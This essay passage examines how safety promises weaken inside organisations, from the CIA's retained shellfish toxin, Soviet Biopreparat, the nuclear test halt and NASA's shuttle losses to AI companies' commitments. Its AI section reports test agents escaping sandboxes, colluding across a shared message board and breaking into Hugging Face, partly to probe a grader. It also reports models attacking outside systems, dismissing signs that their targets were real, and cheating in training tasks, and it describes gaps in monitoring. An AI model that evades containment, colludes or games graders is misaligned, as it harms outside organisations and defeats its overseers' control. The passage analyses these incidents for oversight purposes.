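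Gordon said that years of costly work had gone into the toxin, that it might be useful in medical research or in suicide pills for agents, and that the CIA should keep a "potential capability" in case someone asked for one. Nobody did, and the CIA ran no experiments on the toxin in the five years it was stored. Money and promotion hardly figure as motives in his explanation. Agency loss here came from something like professional thrift, because people who knew how hard the toxin was to make could not bring themselves to throw it away.

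Gordon also argued that he had not disobeyed anyone, because his group regarded the toxin as a chemical rather than a biological weapon, and because Nixon's order covered the military and not the CIA. The first argument is weak, because the White House statement expressly covered toxins made by chemical synthesis. Gordon had obtained a copy of that statement, and his own draft memorandum had listed shellfish poison among the materials the order put at risk. His second argument was stronger, since the public statements referred to "military programs" and assigned disposal to the Defense Department. But he thought the question fell into a grey area and did not consult a lawyer or his superiors. This was therefore mainly a case of disobedience, though the ambiguity in the order made it easier for him to disobey.

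The order also became weaker as it was passed down. The National Security Council sent a secret memorandum on toxins to several officials, including Richard Helms, then the CIA's director. Helms testified that he had no doubt the policy applied to the CIA. He and his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, agreed to end the programme, and Karamessines instructed Gottlieb orally. Karamessines said that the instruction covered anything in the CIA's own custody, and that Gottlieb later reported the job done. Gordon swore that no order to search for and destroy the CIA's stocks reached him, and that he would have been a "darned fool" to ignore one. Gottlieb did not testify at the three days of hearings, so they do not establish where the instruction stopped.

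Helms had little chance of noticing. He believed that all the biological material was at Fort Detrick, and when the committee's chairman asked who had told him it had been destroyed, he said he had read about it in the newspapers. He trusted Karamessines and Gottlieb so completely that he said a conversation with them was as good as an order written in blood. He also hadn't told the White House group studying the policy that the CIA had such a stock, and he described withholding this as normal practice for secret activities. The people who drafted the order may therefore not have known that the CIA held anything it covered.

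The vault measured about 8 feet by 10, so a simple inventory would have exposed the toxin, but Gordon never took one. According to the CIA's own account, people familiar with the project had the impression that the Army had destroyed the material, although no record confirmed it.

The toxin was discovered because the CIA's leaders kept asking. From 1973, James Schlesinger and then his successor, Colby, told employees to report any past activity that might be questionable. The law at the time gave little protection to officials who disclosed such things. In April 1975, nearly two years later, an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the link with Fort Detrick. A search uncovered the vault's contents within weeks, and the CIA informed the White House and then the Senate. Colby admitted that he could not be sure he had asked all the right questions.

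*Church Committee Created*, a history page published by the Senate, states that the CIA directly violated a presidential order. The testimony points more narrowly to three people who were carelessly supervised. Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. He may have been right, but the CIA kept few records and did not count its poisons, so it was poorly placed to know whether there had been other cases.

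### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union broke a similar promise on a far larger scale. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. (The convention took effect only in March 1975, so for most of the time Gordon's toxin was in the vault, it breached a president's order rather than a treaty in force.) In April 1974 a Soviet agency ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug business. It eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

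Soviet leaders authorised this cheating for most of the programme's life. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, reportedly persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the country needed biological weapons. Biopreparat's scientists bred antibiotic-resistant bacteria and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in a ten-month production cycle. The Ministry of Defence ran its own laboratories, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from one in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

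On this evidence, the staff loyally followed their leaders' secret orders, which contradicted the public promise. Many also believed they were keeping up with an enemy. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had thought America's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax until he toured American sites in December 1991. The CIA's toxin, public knowledge since 1975, may have made that belief easier to hold.

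From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged information about their laboratories, but the Soviet Union disclosed none of its offensive work. Western governments got their first detailed account of it only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than they had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let foreign experts in. The experts visited four sites in 1991 and found laboratories stripped of equipment and production tanks scrubbed sterile, while their hosts denied any offensive work.

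By then the leaders' orders had begun to change. Alibek says that he drafted a decree ending Biopreparat's offensive work, and that Gorbachev signed it in the spring of 1990. He also says that Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, got a paragraph added requiring the organisation to keep its facilities ready for further production. Managers could cite different parts of such a decree to justify either dismantling a factory or keeping it. If Alibek's account is accurate, nobody could fully obey the order, and Kalinin benefited from the contradiction he had introduced.

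Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew, and when. Alibek says that Gorbachev approved an ambitious five-year plan for the programme in 1986, which would make him a knowing participant almost from the start. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on papers kept by Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official, which show that a senior colleague described the programme to Gorbachev in writing in May 1990. Ignorance cannot plausibly excuse his denials to Western leaders after that date. It is less clear why he did not end the programme openly. He may have feared the embarrassment of confessing, or doubted that the generals would obey him. In Putnam's terms, the breach was voluntary if he was avoiding embarrassment, but at least partly involuntary if the generals would not have obeyed.

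Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, went further. In 1992 he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, acknowledged the military's part in the Sverdlovsk deaths, and banned further offensive work by decree. Alibek moved to the United States that year and, as an insider, confirmed what Pasechnik had said. But the American and British governments considered Russia's 1992 formal declaration under the convention badly incomplete, particularly about Biopreparat and the production of weapons. In September Russia agreed with both governments to allow visits. Foreign experts saw more of Biopreparat's sites, but the Ministry of Defence never opened its main biological laboratories to them, and the arrangement gradually ended in the mid-1990s.

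Yeltsin looks like the best example here of a leader who promised sincerely and could not deliver. He had told the world more about Russia's biological weapons programme than his officials wanted to admit, and he relied on military men to shut it down. But he did not insist on opening the laboratories and had other crises to deal with, so it is hard to tell whether he was unable to end the programme or not interested enough. The US State Department has said since 2021 that it believes Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

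### The American halt to nuclear tests

The United States last carried out a nuclear test explosion on 23 September 1992, under the Nevada desert. Its weapons laboratories had long opposed a halt to testing. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the country's nuclear weapons, helped talk President Carter out of a complete ban. Their scientists relied on test explosions to check designs, train successors and build their reputations.

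Congress first imposed the halt on US nuclear testing, through a law that President Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. The law stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more tests, mostly for safety, and banned testing from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt without conducting any of those 15 tests, and in 1995 he decided to seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosion.

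The laboratories received two things in return. One was the stockpile stewardship programme, whose purpose is to keep old warheads working without exploding any. Staff take some warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing. They also set off ordinary explosives around amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction, and compare the measurements with computer simulations and data from earlier tests. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on this work. The programme paid for some of the world's fastest computers and a stadium-sized laser at Livermore, which gave physicists who could no longer test bombs other ambitious work to do.

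The laboratories also received a formal say in whether the halt could continue. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts, assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable. Since 2002 the law has required them to state whether they need a nuclear test to resolve a problem. The secretaries of defence and energy may add comments but must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged. Clinton had promised that he would be prepared to leave the test ban treaty and resume testing if his advisers could no longer vouch for an essential type of weapon.

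Before 1992, a halt to testing threatened the laboratories' most important work. These arrangements made the halt the main reason for their new machines, and a return to testing might have prompted Congress to ask why it was paying for so much simulation. The directors had an official way to say that the limit had become unsafe, so they did not have to hide their doubts or work around it. Putnam observed that governments could agree at the 1978 Bonn economic summit partly because each contained a powerful group that already wanted what the other governments were asking for. Stewardship partly created such a group inside the weapons laboratories.

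Critics saw it as a payoff, and the arrangement does give the directors leverage. A director whose signature helps keep the halt in place can ask for a larger budget, and politicians can't easily tell a real technical worry from a bargaining position. Aghion and Tirole's distinction applies here, because the president has formal authority to resume testing and the directors have much of the knowledge he would base that decision on.

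The money was only part of the reason the halt held. The Cold War had ended, and the government wanted few new designs. A nuclear explosion is also much harder to conceal than a jar in a freezer. It needs a deep shaft, months of preparation and the president's approval, and seismometers around the world would probably record it. The laboratories could hardly have broken the halt in secret, but they could have campaigned to end it, as they did in 1978. The stewardship programme is therefore better evidence about how to stop leaders from abandoning a limit than about how to stop staff from disobeying one.

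The limit also needed a clear definition. During an earlier testing halt, from 1958 to 1961, Los Alamos ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which President Eisenhower approved on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. Clinton's ban on any nuclear yield removed that ambiguity, at least for the United States.

The halt has held, though no treaty in force requires it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. A president could still order an explosive nuclear test, but Congress would have to fund it.

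### Whether bureaucracies keep treaties

Abram Chayes, a law professor who had been the State Department's legal adviser under President Kennedy, argued in *An Inquiry into the Working of Arms Control Agreements* (1972) that a modern government is more likely to keep a treaty because it is a collection of large organisations. He thought pessimists about arms control were wrong to treat a state as one person who repeatedly works out whether cheating would be worthwhile.

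He argues that a serious arms treaty has to get past the military, the diplomats, the weapons experts and the legislature before the leader signs it, and each can demand changes. By the time of signing, the main opponents have usually won concessions and put their names to the result. The treaty then becomes routine, because officials write budgets, plans and instructions that assume it, and most of them follow instructions without questioning the treaty again. Anyone who wants to break it has to propose doing so, reopen the debate with colleagues who now have a stake in compliance and win it, and involve enough people to do the work, any of whom might object or leak.

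The halt to nuclear testing fits Chayes's account closely. The laboratories bargained over its terms and got something they valued. In a yearly procedure, continuing the halt was the default unless a director objected. Anyone who wanted to resume testing had to persuade the White House, and for three decades nobody did.

The toxin affair partly supports Chayes. The Army, which held nearly all of the American stockpile, destroyed it so thoroughly that, according to one senator at the Church Committee's hearings, scientists considered some of the procedures redundant. The failure happened at the CIA, where the internal checks that Chayes describes were missing. The CIA had not told the study group about its stock, the order was passed on by word of mouth, and only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the Fort Detrick work. Lawyers and rival departments therefore had no chance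 to object.

A violation is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. As a rough illustration, suppose that each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. Three people would have about an 86 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years. With 300 people, the chance would be less than one in a million.

Biopreparat is a serious problem for this reasoning. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet fifteen years passed before a senior insider gave the West a detailed account. Many of the staff knew only their own part, they had no free press or independent court to go to, and they could expect severe punishment for talking. Under those conditions, the chance that any one employee would report the programme was far below 1 percent a year, and their decisions to keep quiet were not independent because they shared the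 same reasons.

The Soviet case also counts against Chayes's point about routine. Biopreparat had budgets, plans, careers and factories that all depended on the weapons work continuing. When Gorbachev and Yeltsin ordered the work to stop, the routines that Chayes expected to protect a treaty protected the violation instead. Chayes could fairly answer that he was writing about bureaucracies that had committed themselves to a treaty, which the Soviet weapons institutes never had. But that answer weakens his argument considerably, because a foreign government cannot easily tell which departments have committed themselves and which have only kept quiet while the diplomats signed.

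Critics of the view that states mostly keep their treaties also object that governments tend to sign agreements that require little of them, so a good record of compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep. By 1969 Nixon's generals put little value on germ weapons, and the Army gave them up, whereas Gordon and his two colleagues kept the toxin they valued.

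## How a safety rule weakens when nobody breaks it openly

A safety rule can drift, or weaken gradually, without anyone hiding a violation or deciding to change the rule. Nathan Gordon, by contrast, kept the CIA's shellfish toxin without telling his superiors. Similarly, at the hypothetical AI company that promised four weeks of testing, an engineer who tested for two weeks and recorded four would be disobeying. But the rule could drift even if every manager who allowed a shorter test gave honest reasons and wrote them down, because the next manager would look up what the company did last time and use that as a guide.

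The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called it the "normalization of deviance". It begins when equipment does something its designers did not intend. Engineers investigate and conclude, with some evidence, that they can tolerate it. They then expect a certain amount of damage where they once expected none. When something slightly worse happens, they compare it with this new baseline instead of the original design, so the change looks small. Every safe flight in between seems to confirm their judgement.

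Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures for accepting risk, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. They compared each new decision with the previous one rather than with the original design, so they could not see how far they had moved from it.

### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Each shuttle took off using two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments. The design was meant to keep hot gas from ever damaging the O-rings.

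On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one O-ring. Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, investigated. Tests on deliberately cut rings suggested that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin. When erosion returned in 1984, it was shallower than in 1981, and Marshall accepted it as within past experience.

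In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot where gas had blown past the first ring towards the second. Marshall accepted that too, partly because the second ring would serve as a backup. But in 1982 NASA had stopped counting on that backup in its list of critical parts. Three months after the January launch, a ring in the nozzle joint failed to seal at all, and gas damaged the ring behind it. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for each flight that followed.

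The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was well below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F at launch. In a teleconference that evening, they recommended waiting until the seals reached at least 53°F, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. Mulloy objected that the data did not support a temperature limit, since gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. That comparison covered only flights with damage. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, later added the undamaged flights, which made the link between cold and damage clear. All four flights with seals at 63°F or colder had suffered damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

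Thiokol's managers asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". The managers then recommended a launch over their engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that he had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required proof that a launch was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

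The Rogers commission was harsher than Vaughan, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The two accounts are partly compatible. Customer pressure explains why the managers wanted to launch, and four years of accepted damage help explain how they could think launching was reasonable.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before Challenger were too few to settle the disagreement. If the risk were 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79 percent, and even at 1 in 25 it would be 38 percent. Over the whole programme,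 NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

### What had returned before Columbia

The other shuttle was Columbia, which broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had broken a hole in the left wing. NASA's original requirements allowed no such debris, but foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight, and staff had come to see the damage as a maintenance problem. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on at least six earlier flights. After the one in October 2002, NASA launched its next shuttle before staff had finished working out why the foam had come off.

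The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work and help, found that NASA had repeated the pattern. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The board concluded that engineers once again had to prove that something was unsafe. After Challenger, NASA had created an independent safety office, as the Rogers commission recommended, but the shuttle programme still funded the people who checked its safety.

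The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority to own the shuttle's technical requirements, with sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In the sequence Vaughan describes, people trying to meet a launch date would no longer be the ones who judge whether an anomaly is acceptable.

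Independent engineers could still get used to a recurring fault, and leaders could overrule them. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally opposed a shuttle launch because foam might break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. His decision was risky, but everyone involved knew who had made it and why.

### The attack on Hugging Face

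OpenAI's security tests in the summer of 2026 also relied on a barrier that staff had already seen leak. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well the company's models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with controls meant to keep AI agents off the internet and reveal suspicious activity. These controls were an internal standard rather than a public pledge, but the company's wider promises about dangerous models depend on them, because staff cannot test such models safely without containing them.

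Between 8 and 13 July, agents bypassed the controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they believed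 that a grader would check their records and reject the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

OpenAI deliberately ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that stop dangerous requests in its products, because a test of what a model can do is misleading if a filter blocks its attempts. The tests also lacked the standing instructions that restrain models in products and the automatic reviewer that checks their riskier actions. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. It had concentrated its monitoring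 on the work it considered riskiest.

OpenAI estimates that the instructions and software in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company ran these checks itself, after its staff knew what to look for, so the monitors it had in June might have done worse.

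OpenAI's timeline shows several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note for other agents in a shared internal service | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through that service | Around this time, one team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the service and scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, recognised the message board and advised that the test need not stop |
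| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI had approved a restart of the tests, and reported no further alert until 19 July |

The team that noticed the problem in May could have raised it with senior security staff, and the on-call staff could have stopped the run in June. The leaders who handled the July outage could have kept the tests closed for longer. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to those leaders, but on-call staff had recognised the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen signs of it in May. The people handling the outage treated the takeover as a security flaw, which they fixed and reported to the software's maker. Their repairs also wiped the agents' messages,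 but the agents had a new board within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI also did not discover the attack as it happened. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected those attacks to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the findings as several warning signs that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". By using the stronger wording, OpenAI conceded that staff had enough information to act.

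OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity when its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The company also now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has tightened the isolation of its test environments and promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart.

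In August OpenAI was still developing some of these measures, including automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape a month later and paused training again. Gioino also quotes Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, as saying that models inside AI companies often run without safeguards and that this was "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents.

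### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar failures. It found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines, which belonged to a testing partner called Irregular, were online. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither noticed for about three months.

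Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. It acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring them live, could have revealed the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, the company added that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Reviewers reading a random 1 percent of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six relevant ones.

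In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in August it also blamed two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, it conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Better-sealed test environments would address the operational failure, but the later findings also raise doubts about the tests Anthropic uses to decide whether a model is ready.

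The August post describes something closer to drift in another part of the company. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of automated tasks, some of which accidentally reward cheating. Software flags suspicious tasks, and a person decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, staff were creating tasks faster than the company could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer than they should have been. A busy reviewer who dismisses a flag and sees nothing go wrong has some reason to dismiss the next one faster. If this was drift, dismissals should have become more common over time, but Anthropic does not report whether they did.

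Anthropic admitted that in the tests run by its partner it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It has since added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. Anthropic is also tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

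### Drift, error or accepted risk

The case for drift is much weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for Challenger, though the warning signs look very similar. NASA's staff spent more than four years approving damage in writing, and they justified later approvals by earlier ones. At OpenAI, eleven weeks passed between the first file that agents are known to have left in the shared service and the July escape. The only documented judgement from that time that staff could live with a known anomaly is the advice of 27 June. It resembles an early step in Vaughan's sequence, but there is no public evidence that anyone later relied on it as a precedent. Staff also reacted more strongly on 5 July than they had in June, whereas drift should have weakened their reactions.

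Simple mistakes in a new situation explain more. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and the agents used flaws that the software's maker had not known about. On-call staff in June had no earlier disaster to compare it with, and could reasonably have thought it was a messy test that was staying inside the company. Novelty is a weaker excuse for the leaders' ignorance in July, because two groups of staff had noticed the agents' strange behaviour and could have reported it without understanding it.

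Leaders also knowingly accepted some of the risk. Somebody chose to run the tests without classifiers and to deploy monitors elsewhere first. But a leader can accept the risk of a poorly monitored test without imagining that it will end in an attack on another company. It would be more serious if leaders knew agents were escaping and let the tests continue. No public evidence shows this, though the main evidence against it is OpenAI's own account.

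Anthropic's open internet connection looks like a mistake, since nobody can accept an anomaly before noticing it. But a safety rule can also weaken without anyone making exceptions to it. When Anthropic began its security tests in February 2025, with a much weaker model and 40 challenges, a loosely sealed environment may have been good enough. By 2026 the models could do far more damage in the same kind of environment, so the same standard gave less protection.

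Internal records could show which of the three explanations fits what happened at OpenAI. The most useful would be whatever the on-call staff wrote on 27 June. If they noted that agents had done this before without causing harm, that would point to drift. If they misunderstood what the agents could reach, that would point to error. If someone messaged a senior manager, who replied that the schedule came first, that would be evidence of accepted risk. It would also help to know whether anyone had proposed monitoring these tests before July and, if so, why the company turned the proposal down. The person who approved the restart on 7 July could say what they had been told about the message board.

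No outside inquiry has published answers to these questions. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's own investigation. They therefore learned a great deal about the agents' thinking and much less about the staff. METR has also called for fuller root-cause inquiries after such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. They still would not explain why someone let the test run on 27 June. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make some of the relevant records public.

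## When leaders underfund or rewrite their own promises

Leaders can weaken a safety promise themselves, because they control its budget and wording and may be tempted to change either once keeping the promise means giving something up. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but not when it has to be carried out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain announces that it will never build dams there. But if people move in anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who expect this will build.

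### A pause that was worth promising

Suppose a chief executive is deciding in January whether to promise that her company will pause if its next model crosses a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready. She puts the chance of that at one in four. If people believe the promise, it will bring in $300 million from customers who trust the company and researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A pause would cost $1 billion, because a rival three months behind would catch up, but it would save $400 million in expected accident losses, leaving a net cost of $600 million. A promise she keeps is therefore worth $300 million minus a quarter of $600 million, or $150 million, so she makes it.

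In June the model crosses the threshold. The company already has the $300 million, so that money no longer affects the decision. Pausing would now cost it $600 million, while breaking her word would cost perhaps $200 million in lost trust, so she releases the model. Nothing since January has surprised her, and she may have been sincere when she promised. If the rival had been a year behind, and a pause had cost only $300 million, she would have kept her word.

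Customers and researchers who can do the same sum won't believe her in January, and then she loses the $300 million too. She would be better off if something made breaking the promise cost her more than $600 million. (The sum leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else, which is the main reason to want the pause.)

A leader can honestly revise a promise only if she has learned something she did not know when she made it. If testers discover in June that the danger test was faulty and the model is harmless, the chief executive can honestly drop the promised pause, because she would have made an exception for that case in January if she had thought of it. Dropping the pause because rivals are close is different. She could have made that exception in January too, but the promise would then have been worth much less to the people she wanted to impress. In practice the two kinds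 of revision are hard to tell apart, because a leader who wants to drop a promise can nearly always point to something she has learned since.

### Promises without a budget

A leader can also keep a promise in place but deny it the resources it needs. Organisation theorists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy but its daily work stays the same. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often take on offices and procedures because outsiders expect them. When these would interfere with the work, managers keep them separate from it and avoid inspecting too closely. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) that many large American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares but didn't carry them out. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the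 board.

Staff in a decoupled organisation are doing what their leaders pay them to do. Decoupling still looks like agency loss from outside, because the promised work doesn't get done in either case.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent. People who have lost a budget dispute may be biased, but Leike made a similar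 complaint under his own name, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

Outsiders could hardly have measured the shortfall, because the promise could be read in several ways. Suppose OpenAI's machines could do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023. The team might have been due 20 units every year, or 20 units over four years, which is five a year. If the company's capacity then grew fivefold, even the more generous reading would give the team 4 percent of the new total.

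Leaders can withhold time as well as money. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after squeezing its internal safety testing into one week, according to a Washington Post article cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before release, but the promise set no minimum time, so a week of testing could satisfy it. If leaders had already settled on the launch date, the tests could have delayed it only by revealing something alarming within that week.

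Both episodes show how leaders can underfund a promise. They are weak evidence about how OpenAI behaves now, because they are more than two years old and the company has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, one of which included testing before release. Apple joined them in 2024. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

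The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and Huang's team suspects that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the lower figure fits the rest of the data. The other five earned at most two of the three available points, so the average can't be higher than 20.8 percent. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to report flaws, at 34.4 percent.

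One indicator directly relevant to underfunding is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did so.

A company can score low without having broken its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to say little about how they guard their model weights. Some scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they made none. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, which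 it would probably have done anyway to sell them. The scores therefore can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour.

Vague promises also make it easier for a company's practice to differ from its stated policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer in 2024 that most of the companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. A company could offer rewards for reporting flaws, exclude many flaws in the models themselves from the scheme, and still arguably comply.

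### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic openly rewrote its best-known promise in February 2026. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had promised to pause development and release if a model was going to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. In October 2024, according to the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company restated its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

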